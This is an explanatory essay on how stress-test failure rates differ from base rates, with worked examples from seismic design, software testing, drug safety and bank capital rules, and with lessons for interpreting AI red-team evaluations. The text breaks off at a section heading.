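# Stress tests and observed failure rates in finance, engineering and drug safety, and what AI evaluation can borrow

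## Two kinds of evidence about failure

Banks, engineers and drug regulators use two kinds of evidence to judge how likely a loan book, a bridge or a medicine is to fail. One is the stress test, which applies severe conditions that the tester chooses. A bank works out what it would lose in a deep recession, an engineer loads a structure well above its working load, and a drug company gives volunteers more than the recommended dose. The other is the base rate, which is how often a failure occurs per unit of ordinary use. The unit may be a year, a patient or, for a safety device that acts only when needed, a single demand. AI developers now deal with both kinds of evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the usual safety evaluation of a new model, in which the laboratory assembles adversarial prompts, scores the answers for harmfulness and publishes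 the results. This is a stress test, and its results are separate from the base rate, which is how often the model gives harmful answers to its ordinary users.

Stress-test failure rates and base rates are easy to confuse because both are often given as percentages. A product that fails in 40% of its stress tests may fail in only 0.05% of ordinary uses. The stress-test result is a conditional probability, the chance of failure given that a severe condition has arisen, and it doesn't measure how often that condition arises. The base rate combines easy and hard conditions in the proportions in which they occur in ordinary use, so it doesn't show how the product behaves in any one of them.

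### How conditions and rates combine

An elementary identity joins the two. Divide everything that can happen in use into conditions that do not overlap. The overall failure rate is then the sum, over all the conditions, of the chance of each condition times the chance of failure in it:

P(failure) = Σ P(condition) × P(failure given that condition)

By the law of total probability, a product's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates under each condition, weighted by how often each condition occurs. Suppose that a severe condition occurs in 0.1% of uses and causes failure in 40% of them, while the product fails in 0.01% of all other uses. In a million uses, the severe condition occurs 1,000 times and causes 400 failures, and the other 999,000 uses produce about 100. The overall failure rate is therefore about 0.05%, and the severe condition accounts for about 80% of failures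 even though it occurs in only 0.1% of uses.

Now let the frequency of the severe condition vary and leave the product exactly as it was.

| Severe condition, share of uses | Failure rate in the stress test | Overall failure rate | Share of failures from the severe condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 40% | 0.010% | 4% |
| 0.01% | 40% | 0.014% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 0.050% | 80% |
| 1% | 40% | 0.41% | 98% |

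The overall rate rises about fortyfold from the top row to the bottom, while the stress result stays at 40%. A repair that halves the failure rate under severe conditions to 20% lowers the overall rate from 0.05% to 0.03% in the third row but barely changes it in the top row.

The overall failure rate also isn't enough to infer the rate under a severe condition. An analyst might know only that the overall rate is 0.05% and that the severe condition makes up 0.1% of uses. The failure rate in that condition could then be anywhere from zero, if none of the failures occurred there, to 50%, if all of them did.

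American earthquake engineers use the identity to set building codes. Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues (2007), in *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States*, calculated the chance that a building collapses within 50 years. They started from a hazard curve, which gives the annual chance that shaking at a site exceeds each level, and a probability distribution for the building's collapse capacity, the strongest shaking it can withstand. The capacity is uncertain because two earthquakes of the same nominal strength can shake a building differently, and because construction quality varies. For each possible capacity, they multiplied the annual chance of stronger shaking by the probability of that capacity, then added up the results. Engineers call this sum the risk integral, and it is an application of the theorem of total probability.

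The stress figure here is the chance of collapse under the "maximum considered earthquake", which over most of the country meant shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. The paper put this chance of collapse at about 10% for buildings that meet the code, and emphasized that it is "conceptually and numerically different" from the chance of collapse in 50 years. A site in the San Francisco Bay Area and one near Memphis had the same 10% chance of collapse under that earthquake and the same 2% chance of stronger shaking in 50 years, but their calculated 50-year collapse risks were 1.1% and 0.7%.

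Multiplying 2% by 10% would have given 0.2% for both sites, which is far too low because buildings also collapse at other levels of shaking. Weaker shaking happens more often, and shaking stronger than the reference level has a more than 10% chance of causing collapse. How much these other levels add depends on the shape of the hazard curve, which differs between the two regions. The example with two conditions leaves out this difficulty. Real conditions usually lie on a scale, and a stress test at one point on that scale gives only one term of a long sum, so even knowing exactly how often the tested scenario occurs may not be enough to calculate the overall failure rate.

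Frequencies can differ by much more than they do between these two sites. Near very active faults, the code caps the design shaking at a lower level than the risk calculation would require. *A Risk-Targeted Alternative to Deterministic Capping* (Luco, Liu and Rukstales, 2017) found that the return period of the design shaking, the average time between occurrences, ranged from 181 years along parts of the San Andreas Fault to about 3,800 years elsewhere. The calculated risk of collapse ranged from about 1% to 9.5% in 50 years. These figures come from a model, and nobody has checked them against counts of actual collapses. The calculation also uses a generic curve for how buildings respond to shaking. *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* (2015) cautions that this curve may understate the risk where the geology differs greatly from the setting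 it was based on.

Banks apply similar reasoning to a whole distribution of losses when they compute unexpected loss, the gap between the average loss and a high percentile of the modelled losses.

### What a record without failures can establish

One way to estimate how often failures happen is to observe ordinary use and count them. This works well when failures are common. When they are rare, the count may be zero even though the true failure rate is not.

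If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact solution, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, the bound is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With 30 trials, the exact bound is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%. With 300 trials, the exact bound is 0.99% and the rule gives 1%.

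*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented the rule to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. At this level of confidence, a surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can exclude only a death rate above about 3%. Drug researchers use the same arithmetic to work out what a planned study could show. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller after its approval, used a sample size of 1,250 patients because its investigators thought that number feasible within two years. They then calculated that finding no liver events in that many patients would bound the rate at 2.4 per 1,000. In AI evaluation, Kaur calculates that a laboratory needs 299 prompts without a harmful answer to rule out a harm rate of 1% with a 5%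 chance of error. For the product in the worked example, a bound of 0.05% would require about 6,000 uses without a failure.

Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the 95% means software worse than the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, as readers often assume. To claim that, the assessor needs a prior, which is a view of the likely failure rates before the test began.

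The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate. A product that never fails and one that fails once in 10,000 uses would both usually get through 300 trials without a failure, and the rule gives both a bound of 1%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds out of caution may backfire once the figure enters a later calculation or decision. In drug safety, for example, regulatory guidance recommends the rule of three over the rate of spontaneous reports for side effects that never appeared in trials and were found only after approval. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make such effects look more frequent than they are.

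A clean record also provides less evidence when the failure is rarer. Kaur compares two possible harm rates for a model, 0.1% and 0.05%. A run of 520 prompts without harm is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it barely helps to choose between them.

All of this assumes independent trials, but real failures tend to cluster. Software may handle most inputs correctly and fail on a run of similar ones. Salako and Zhao model this with a second parameter, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If software fails on 1% of demands and its trials are independent, it has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. With the same overall failure rate, their formula raises that chance to about 22% if half of all failures lead straight to another failure, and to about 73% if nine in ten do. In the extreme case, where a failure always follows a failure and a success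 always follows a success, 300 clean tests contain no more information than one. They warn that an assessor who ignores even slight correlation may end up with "seriously misplaced confidence".

The rule also depends on later use resembling the trials. Suppose the product in the worked example goes through 3,000 uses without a failure, which it has about a 22% chance of doing. The rule then gives a bound of 0.1%, which is above the true rate of 0.05%. If the severe condition later becomes ten times as common, the true rate rises to 0.41%, four times the bound. The test and the arithmetic were sound, but the mixture of conditions changed, and the record from the old mixture can't be applied to the new one unless somebody also knows the failure rate within each condition.

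Another, more practical requirement is that the observers would have noticed a failure if one had occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long.

Stress tests can make up for part of this weakness, because the rule of three also applies within a single condition. Thirty independent trials under the severe condition, all without failure, bound the failure rate in that condition at about 10%. If the condition makes up 0.1% of uses, it can add at most about 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate. About 30,000 trials of ordinary use would be needed to include 30 severe ones. This saving depends on the 0.1% figure, which the stress test cannot measure.

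### What a severe test is for

The purpose of a test determines whether the tester needs to know how common the severe conditions are. The three main purposes are finding a weakness, showing a margin and estimating a rate.

Manufacturers look for weaknesses in a prototype by shaking, heating and cooling it far beyond normal use until something breaks, a practice known as highly accelerated life testing. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, write that engineers should then trace the cause of the failure, ask whether it could occur in actual use, and change the design if it could. The engineers don't need to know how often the failure would occur, but they do need to know enough about real conditions to tell possible failures from impossible ones. Escobar and Meeker cite a case from Nelson in which a company went to great expense to remove a failure that would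 never have occurred in use. They consider it "very risky" to predict normal performance from such tests, partly because manufacturers change the product in response to the results, so the version on sale is no longer the one that failed.

*Showing a margin.* The tester wants to establish that a product withstands at least a certain load. If a beam carries twice its working load in a test, that shows it could do so on that day, however rare such a load may be. The load's frequency matters later, when somebody has to decide whether the margin is large enough. It also matters whether the margin applies to the tested item or to a class of similar ones. The American building provisions assumed, as a judgement from experience, that structures could resist about 1.5 times their design shaking without collapse. The 2007 paper by Luco and colleagues treats that margin as uncertain, and the 10% chance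 of collapse under the maximum considered earthquake is the chance that a particular building falls short of it.

*Estimating a rate*, unlike the other purposes, requires knowing the frequency of every condition that contributes appreciably to the total. For some physical wear processes, engineers can instead convert lifetimes under harsh conditions into lifetimes under normal ones. They do this with an acceleration factor, the modelled ratio by which the harsher condition speeds up failure, but they still have to specify what normal conditions are.

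Software engineers have argued over these purposes for decades. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for defects and includes stress testing, from operational testing, which draws inputs from the same statistical distribution as expected use. Of the two, only operational testing gives a defensible estimate of reliability, and only if the distribution is representative. Debug testing may well find more defects if testers guess correctly where the defects are, and many experienced developers would be alarmed to give it up.

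The paper compares the two methods by how reliable a program is after the testers have fixed everything they found, and neither method was better in general. In some of its cases, the method that was better at finding failures produced the less reliable program, because the failures it found hardly ever occurred in use.

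## Expected, unexpected and stress loss in bank capital

A bank that lends to thousands of companies can be sure that some will default every year, but it can't tell in advance which ones or how many. Banks and their supervisors use three measures of the resulting losses. Expected loss is the average credit loss over a period, usually a year. Unexpected loss is the gap between that average and a high percentile of the modelled distribution of losses. Stress loss is the loss that a bank or supervisor projects for a named scenario, such as a deep recession.

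Expected loss is a base rate converted into money. A bank calculates it by multiplying the probability of default (the share of borrowers likely to default within a year), the exposure at default (the amount they will owe at that point) and the loss given default (the share of that amount the bank will not get back). Suppose a bank has 100 million in corporate loans, each with a 1% probability of default and a 45% loss given default. In an average year, loans worth 1 million default and the bank loses 45% of that amount, so its expected loss is 0.45 million.

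### What pays for each loss

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, explained how banks cover these losses in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). Banks treat expected loss as a cost of lending and cover it with the interest they charge and with provisions, sums set aside from profit for loans they expect to go bad. Interest may also cover some of the losses in a bad year, but the market won't support rates high enough to cover the worst years. For those a bank needs capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Holding enough capital to survive the default of every borrower would be wasteful, so supervisors choose a small probability of insolvency they will accept and set minimum capital to cover unexpected loss up to that point.

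The Basel Committee's earlier proposals required banks to hold capital against both expected and unexpected loss, with an allowance for provisions already made. The Committee later limited the capital requirement to unexpected loss and required banks to show that their provisions cover expected loss. Under the current rules in the Committee's *IRB approach*, banks still have to compare total provisions with total expected loss and deduct any shortfall from their capital. A surplus may count towards capital, but only after supervisors have considered whether the expected loss fully reflects market conditions.

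Banks hold a further buffer above the minimum for stress losses. The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets minimum total capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more, and adds a "capital conservation buffer" of 2.5%. Banks build up this buffer in good times and can draw on it to absorb losses. A bank that does so can keep lending but must limit dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. The Basel buffer is the same for every bank and doesn't depend on a particular scenario, whereas American supervisors use stress-test results to set a stress capital buffer for each large bank.

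### The internal-ratings formula

Under the internal ratings-based approach, many large banks have permission to calculate their minimum capital from their own estimates of default probability and loss given default. The Basel Committee supplies the formula, which converts an average default probability into the default probability in a very bad year. The bad-year figure also depends on how closely the fortunes of different borrowers move together, so the Committee added an assumption about this.

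In a model that Robert Merton published in 1974, a company defaults if its assets are worth less than it owes when its debts fall due. Changes in asset value follow a normal distribution, so a company with a 1% default probability defaults if the change in its asset value is more than 2.33 standard deviations below average. Oldrich Vasicek extended the model to a whole loan book by splitting each company's change in asset value into a part shared by all borrowers and a part specific to that company. The shared part is a single number, which the Basel Committee interprets as the state of the global economy. In a book of very many small loans, the company-specific parts cancel out and only the shared part affects the total loss.

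The Committee used one factor because it wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan and not on the rest of the book. It thought anything else would be too complex for most banks and supervisors. Essentially only models with a single factor and very many small loans have this property. As a result, the formula ignores concentration. A bank that lends only to shipping companies gets the same requirement as a diversified bank whose borrowers have the same ratings, and its supervisor has to deal with the concentration risk separately.

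Regulators, and not the banks, set the correlation, which measures how strongly each borrower depends on the shared factor. For large companies it runs from 24% for the safest borrowers to 12% for the riskiest:

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

Here R is the correlation and PD is the default probability. With a default probability of 1%, R is about 19.3%. The Committee derived the two limits from default records held by supervisors in the G10 countries, a group of large industrial economies. In those records, riskier companies were less correlated with one another, which makes sense if a weak company is more likely to fail for reasons of its own. Correlation also appeared to rise with company size, although the Committee acknowledged that this evidence was not completely conclusive. R is up to four percentage points lower for smaller companies.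 It is fixed at 15% for residential mortgages and 4% for revolving consumer credit.

The next step is to choose how bad a year to consider. The Committee chose the 99.9th percentile, a year so bad that a worse one should come once in a thousand years, which puts the shared factor 3.09 standard deviations on the bad side of its average. The default probability in such a year is:

PD in the bad year = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

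N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, and G is its inverse. For the example book, G(PD) is −2.33 and G(0.999) is 3.09. The expression in square brackets equals −1.08, and N(−1.08) is 14.0%. In the model's one-in-a-thousand year, 14% of the borrowers default instead of 1%. At a loss given default of 45%, the bank loses about 6.31 million.

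Provisions and interest should already cover the expected loss, so the formula subtracts it, leaving an unexpected loss of 6.31 − 0.45 = 5.86 million. The Committee requires banks to estimate loss given default for a downturn, when collateral may sell for less. The formula uses the same estimate to calculate the expected loss, so the regulatory figure is usually somewhat higher than the true average loss.

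So far the calculation counts only defaults within one year. A longer loan can also lose value because the borrower's credit weakens without a default, and the last step adjusts for this:

Maturity adjustment = (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

M is the maturity in years. The adjustment equals 1 for a one-year loan and grows with maturity. It is proportionally larger for safe borrowers, who have more room to be downgraded. In the example, M is 2.5 and b is 0.137, which gives an adjustment of 1.26. The capital requirement is 5.86 × 1.26, or about 7.39 million.

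This can be checked against the Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, which lists a risk weight of 82.06% for a corporate loan with the same default probability and maturity but a loss given default of 40%. The risk weight is proportional to loss given default, so at 45% it is 92.3%, and 8% of that is 7.4%. Scaling other entries in the same way shows how the requirement changes with default probability.

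| Default probability | Expected loss, millions | Capital requirement, millions | Capital as a multiple of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.045 | 2.4 | 53 |
| 1% | 0.45 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 5% | 2.25 | 12.0 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 15.4 | 3.4 |

A hundredfold rise in the base rate of default raises the capital requirement only about sixfold. Safe borrowers seldom default, but their defaults happen disproportionately in bad years, so most of the resources a bank holds against them are for unexpected loss.

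The result also depends heavily on the correlation. If regulators had used 12% for the example book instead of 19.3%, the unexpected loss before the maturity adjustment would be 3.6 million. At 24% it would be 7.5 million, and with no correlation it would be zero. The expected loss would be 0.45 million in every case. A bank can estimate default probability by counting defaults, but to estimate correlation it needs to observe many good and bad years, and bad years are rare.

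Nobody can verify the 99.9% level directly. By the rule of three, establishing an annual failure probability below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent years without a breach. The Basel Committee acknowledged that the figure might seem high and said it chose that level partly to allow for errors in the banks' estimates and in the model.

*Banks' credit loss forecasts* (Birn, Corrias and colleagues, 2023), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, offers a rough historical test using an imaginary bank that held corporate bonds for the past century under today's capital rules, with the default probability fixed at the historical average. If the bank had held only investment-grade bonds, its buffers would have absorbed every year's losses. If it had held only high-yield bonds, its losses in 1932 and 1933 would have used up both the minimum capital and the buffers, and it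 would have fallen below the minimum in 1990 and 2009. The test exaggerates the danger because the bank held no capital beyond the requirements, and a portfolio of only high-yield bonds is far from typical. Even a bank with a true failure probability of 0.1% a year would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a century, so the record doesn't show that the model is wrong.

### A percentile and a story

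A bank calculates unexpected loss from a percentile of a model, without specifying what causes the loss. The 14% default rate in the example follows from an economic factor 3.09 standard deviations worse than average, whether the cause is a war, a banking panic or a collapse in property prices. Stress loss is the estimated loss in a specific scenario, which has no percentile assigned to it. Suppose the bank's economists estimate that 6% of the borrowers would default in a recession in which export orders dry up. At a loss given default of 45%, the stress loss is 2.7 million. That is six times the expected loss and less than half of the model's loss in a one-in-a-thousand year, but the scenario doesn't specify how often such a recession happens.

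The model's percentile for a 6% default rate gives the frequency of all years at least that bad, whatever caused them. The export recession is only one of many ways to reach that rate, so the percentile isn't the recession's probability. The percentile also depends on the model's assumptions. With a correlation of 19.3%, a default rate of 6% or more occurs about once in 58 years, and with a correlation of 12%, about once in 160 years.

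A scenario can also include things that the formula leaves out. If half of the bank's borrowers sell to the same foreign market, the bank's economists can raise the default probabilities of only those companies. The formula treats all the loans as small and separate. A percentile is more useful for setting a common standard, because supervisors can apply the same percentile to every bank without first agreeing on a scenario.

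Supervisors require both calculations. The Basel Committee requires banks that use the formula to test how specific adverse conditions would change their capital requirements. Each bank chooses its own test, subject to review by its supervisor. It should consider at least a mild recession (the Committee's example is two consecutive quarters of zero growth), but it doesn't have to consider the worst case. In this test, the scenario changes the inputs to the formula. If a recession raised the example book's default probability from 1% to 2%, the expected loss would double to 0.9 million, and the capital requirement would rise from 7.4 million to 9.2 million while loan losses were reducing the bank's capital.

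### How expected losses compared with actual losses

The formula's accuracy depends on the default probabilities that banks put into it, which outsiders seldom see in a comparable form. Birn and colleagues used confidential data that 65 large international banks reported to the Basel Committee from the end of 2008 to the end of 2022. For each bank and year, they compared the expected loss rate on loans that had not yet defaulted with the actual loss rate over the following year. They calculated the actual rates from published accounts, dividing the charges that banks took for bad loans and securities by the amounts held. Thirty-six of the banks were European, 18 were from the Americas and 11 from elsewhere, and together they supplied 643 yearly observations.

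Differences between banks' expected losses explained almost 70% of the differences between their actual losses. Banks that reported higher expected loss rates than their peers generally went on to have higher actual ones, and this pattern was fairly consistent from year to year, with a median rank correlation of 66%. The exception was 2021, when the correlation disappeared. The paper attributes this to the pandemic and the government support that came with it.

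However, expected losses explained less than 5% of the variation in a bank's actual losses from one year to another. The median correlation between yearly changes in expected and actual loss rates was zero across banks, and only six of the 60 banks with enough data had a statistically significant positive correlation. Expected losses predicted neither sudden spikes nor gradual trends in actual losses.

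The paper also estimates how much capital this poor timing would require. For each bank, it uses hindsight to find the lowest constant capital ratio that would have covered losses in every year. At more than three-quarters of the banks, the resources implied by that ratio over the whole period totaled more than twice the actual losses. The extra was needed because a requirement that doesn't rise before a bad year must always be high enough to cover one. Actual requirements were even more conservative.

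Birn and colleagues describe several weaknesses in these comparisons. The two sets of figures come from different sources and cover different assets. The accounts include some securities that carry only market risk, while the supervisory data include credit lines and other off-balance-sheet commitments. Actual losses can also include losses on loans made during the year, which the forecast was not meant to cover. Some of these mismatches make expected losses look too high relative to actual losses, and others make them look too low. When Birn and colleagues dropped the observations with the largest measurable mismatches, the results were similar, at 7% of the variation over time and 63% of the differences between banks. They could not establish whether particular banks reported biased forecasts. The period is also short for studying bad years, since it contains only the end of one financial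 crisis and a pandemic in which governments supported borrowers on an unusual scale.

### A long-run rate used as a forecast

The poor timing of the banks' loss estimates was partly deliberate. The Basel Committee requires default probabilities for companies to be long-run averages of yearly default rates, with a margin of conservatism for likely errors. These "through the cycle" estimates are meant to hold across good years and bad. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, supervisors wanted to avoid estimates that were too optimistic in calm years and then jumped in a recession, which would raise capital requirements when banks could least afford it. Birn and colleagues therefore found it "hardly surprising" that expected losses failed to follow actual ones.

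Reported default rates can rank banks correctly and still be poor forecasts for individual years. Suppose the default rate in the example book is 0.6% in nine years out of ten and 4.6% in the tenth. The long-run average is 1%, as the bank reports, but no single year has a default rate of 1%. The bank loses 0.27 million in a good year and 2.07 million in a bad one, against an expected loss of 0.45 million. At a second bank, borrowers default three times as often in both good and bad years, and the bank correctly reports 3%. The reported rates rank the two banks correctly every year, but they explain none of the variation from year to year because they never change.

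A failure to predict next year's losses is therefore weak evidence against a through-the-cycle estimate. The fair test compares the reported rate with the average default rate over many years, good and bad. Validating default probabilities over a full cycle also doesn't show that a bank can predict when the next downturn will come. If the bank used the 1% rate to decide how much cash to keep for the coming year, it would keep too much in most years and far too little in a downturn.

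More responsive estimates could do better, but they don't always. Birn and colleagues looked at a model that forecasts total losses at American banks from signs of financial overheating, such as rapid credit growth. Yearly changes in its forecasts had an 82% correlation with changes in actual losses. But the model covers a whole banking system, where the peculiarities of individual banks average out, and Birn and colleagues cite doubts in several papers about whether anyone can reliably forecast turning points as they happen. They also tested default forecasts from the credit-rating company Moody's and found a correlation of only 31.5% for 2002 to 2021, which was not statistically significant. The correlation rose to 80% when they treated each forecast as if Moody's had made it a year earlier, so the forecasts did respond to conditions, but about a year too late.

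Some errors in the banks' estimates were predictable from information available at the time. Losses tended to persist from one year to the next, so a bank that had just had high losses could expect higher losses than its long-run rate implied. More profitable banks underestimated their later losses by more, which the paper interprets as a sign that good profits encourage optimism. Losses also exceeded predictions by a wider margin two years after credit had grown unusually fast relative to the economy.

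Supervisors can already address this last problem without changing the long-run estimates. National authorities can impose an extra "countercyclical" buffer, normally between zero and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, when they judge that credit is growing too fast, and release it in a downturn. For the example book, the full 2.5% would add about 2.3 million to the capital requirement. Birn and colleagues suggest that authorities check whether they have used this buffer enough to make up for what the banks' estimates miss.

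## How supervisors design, use and misjudge bank stress scenarios

The American stress capital buffer differs from bank to bank, unlike the countercyclical buffer. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, designs a hypothetical severe recession and projects how far each bank's capital would fall. The size of the fall normally determines the bank's buffer. The Fed doesn't assign a probability to the recession, so the buffer depends on how severe a recession the Fed chooses and how well its models estimate the resulting losses.

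The United States first used a bank stress test in 2009, as an ad hoc measure to restore confidence in its banks. Michael Barr, now a Fed governor, was at the Treasury then and recalls the episode in a speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). Annual tests began in 2011, according to *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Cook, 2026).

### From a recession to a loss

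The Fed's framework for designing scenarios has long called for unemployment to rise by three to five percentage points, or by more if needed to reach 10%. This rule makes the test harsher when the economy is strong. Unemployment began at 4.5% in the 2026 scenario and had to rise by 5.5 points, but a rise of three points would have been enough if it had begun at 7%. A Federal Reserve staff memo describes how Fed economists use a macroeconomic model to generate paths for the scenario's variables. *2026 Federal Reserve Stress Test Results* (Federal Reserve, 2026) compares the latest scenario with the previous one.

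| Variable | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | up 5.9 points to 10% | up 5.5 points to 10% |
| Economic output, peak to trough | down 7.8% | down 4.6% |
| House prices | down 33% | down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | down 30% | down 39% |
| Share prices | down 50% | down 58% |
| Three-month Treasury yield | down 4.3 points to 0.1% | down 3.6 points to 0.1% |
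| Ten-year Treasury yield | down 3.3 points to 1.0% | down 1.8 points to 2.3% |
| Extra yield on BBB-rated corporate bonds | up 3.9 points to 5.0% | up 4.7 points to 5.7% |

Which scenario is harsher depends on the bank. A lender with many office loans would probably do worse in the 2026 recession, and one with mostly home mortgages might do better. The Fed labels both scenarios "severely adverse", and a single label like that hides the difference.

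The Fed feeds the scenario into its own models, along with detailed data that each bank reports about its loans, securities and income. For most loans, the models project the same three quantities that make up expected loss, but for the recession instead of an average year. Other models project revenues and expenses. The projections cover nine quarters, from the first quarter of 2026 to the first quarter of 2028 in the latest test.

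Banks with large trading operations also face a "global market shock", a sudden change in market prices that mainly affects their trading positions. Some must also absorb the default of their largest trading counterparty, according to the announcement of the final scenarios (Federal Reserve, 2026). After public comment, the Fed kept the recession as severe as it had proposed. But it reduced the market shocks to certain commodities and to one type of mortgage-backed security, according to its scenario document (Federal Reserve, 2026).

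In June 2026 the Fed published stress test results for 32 banks. In the test's hypothetical recession, the banks would together lose nearly $708 billion. Their combined common equity tier 1 ratio, which is mostly shareholders' equity as a share of risk-weighted assets, would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2% and recover to 12.7% by the end of the scenario. Every bank would stay above the required minimum of 4.5%. Capital falls by much less than the losses because the banks keep earning interest and fees during the recession, and this income absorbs losses first.

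The fall of 1.6 percentage points was the smallest since at least 2020. The figure ranged from 2.1 to 2.8 points between 2020 and 2024, and was 1.8 in 2025. The smaller fall doesn't necessarily mean that the banks had become safer. Compared with 2025, larger loan losses lowered capital by 0.2 points and smaller gains on bonds lowered it by another 0.2, while higher projected interest income and other items raised it by about 0.6. Part of the extra interest income came from the scenario, in which interest rates stayed higher. Part came from the models, which project more income under stress for banks that have recently earned more, so the projection partly extrapolates from a good year. The two tests also covered different groups of banks. Only 22 took part in 2025, because smaller banks generally take the test every other year.

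### From a loss to a capital requirement

The Fed's capital rules convert the projected fall into a requirement as follows:

Stress capital buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + planned dividends)

The ratios are common equity tier 1 ratios, and the dividends are four quarters of planned payments to ordinary shareholders as a share of risk-weighted assets. A bank that starts at 12%, is projected to fall to 9% and plans dividends worth 0.5% has a buffer of 3.5%. Adding the 4.5% minimum gives a requirement of 8%, and the largest banks also have a surcharge, according to Particle News's summary of the 2025 requirements. A bank that enters the recession with exactly 8% could take the projected fall, pay a year's dividends and still have 4.5% at the worst point.

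The 2.5% floor matters a great deal when results are mild. A bank whose ratio fell by 1.6 points, the combined figure for 2026, would get the minimum buffer unless its dividends exceeded 0.9% of risk-weighted assets. Results for individual banks vary widely. American Banker (2026) reports that Deutsche Bank's American business had the largest fall, at 8.2 points, which would normally mean a buffer of at least 8.2%. Three banks that mainly hold securities for clients, Bank of New York Mellon, Northern Trust and State Street, gained a little capital in the 2025 recession scenario. The scenario has almost no influence on the buffers of banks like these, which stay at the floor.

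The 2026 stress test results did not change any bank's capital buffer, because the Federal Reserve Board voted in February 2026 to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that take public comments into account. Barr dissented. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026), he objected to freezing the buffers at "outdated levels" and wanted to use the 2026 test because it reflected the banks' latest risks. Loan balances grew by about 10% in 2025, mostly in credit cards and wholesale lending, and the frozen buffers do not reflect that growth.

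### Institutions that passed and then failed

A stress test can mislead because its model is wrong or because its scenarios leave out conditions that later occur. The remedies differ. New data on defaults may correct a model, but they won't show that the scenarios should include a run on deposits.

The test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had problems of both kinds. These two companies buy American mortgages from lenders and guarantee securities made from them. Their regulator before the financial crisis, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), required them to hold enough capital to survive ten years of large interest-rate changes and heavy mortgage losses. It based the losses on loans made in 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma, one of the worst regional episodes on record. At the end of 2007, Fannie Mae needed about $25 billion of capital to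 pass and held about $49 billion, while Freddie Mac needed about $14 billion and held about $41 billion. The government took control of both companies nine months later and eventually put in about $187 billion.

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) mainly examines how this test projected the performance of 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. OFHEO never updated the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, although mortgage lending changed greatly in those years. OFHEO also assumed too small a fall in house prices in its scenario. Each fault led to a large underestimate of mortgage losses. American house prices fell by about a quarter between 2006 and 2012, and the Fed now tests banks against a 30% fall. Even with a harsher scenario, the old model would have projected losses that were too low.

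Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the European Banking Authority's test in July 2011 with a core capital ratio of 10.4% in the adverse scenario, more than twice the 5% pass mark. Three months later Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue it. Dexia had financed long-term assets with short-term borrowing, and its lenders became unwilling to renew their loans as the European debt crisis worsened. The test measured whether banks had enough capital, but it had no scenario that directly examined whether they could keep borrowing. The capital projection was also open to doubt, because the test applied only limited losses to government bonds that banks intended to keep.

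Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 without ever having taken the Fed's stress test. It had grown quickly and was not due to take part until 2024. The bank had invested its customers' deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day. The test would probably not have revealed the danger anyway, because the Fed's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 were both recessions with very low interest rates. Long-term bonds gain value in those scenarios, so a bank with this portfolio could have looked stronger under stress than before it.

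Interest rates also fall in the 2026 scenario's recession. A scenario with rising rates would fill the gap only if the capital calculation also counted losses on bonds that a bank has not sold. The Fed's results include unrealized gains and losses on some bonds, but only for certain large banks. Silicon Valley Bank's regulatory capital excluded them, so a test with rising rates could still have shown a healthy capital ratio.

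These failures don't show how often stress tests go wrong. Each is well known because the institution failed, and there is no matching list of banks that passed, went through a comparable recession and survived as projected. Even if a recession closely matched a scenario, the results would be hard to interpret. American unemployment rose above 14% in April 2020, worse than in the Fed's scenarios, but government support made the banks' losses a poor test of the models' accuracy.

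### The dispute over publishing the test

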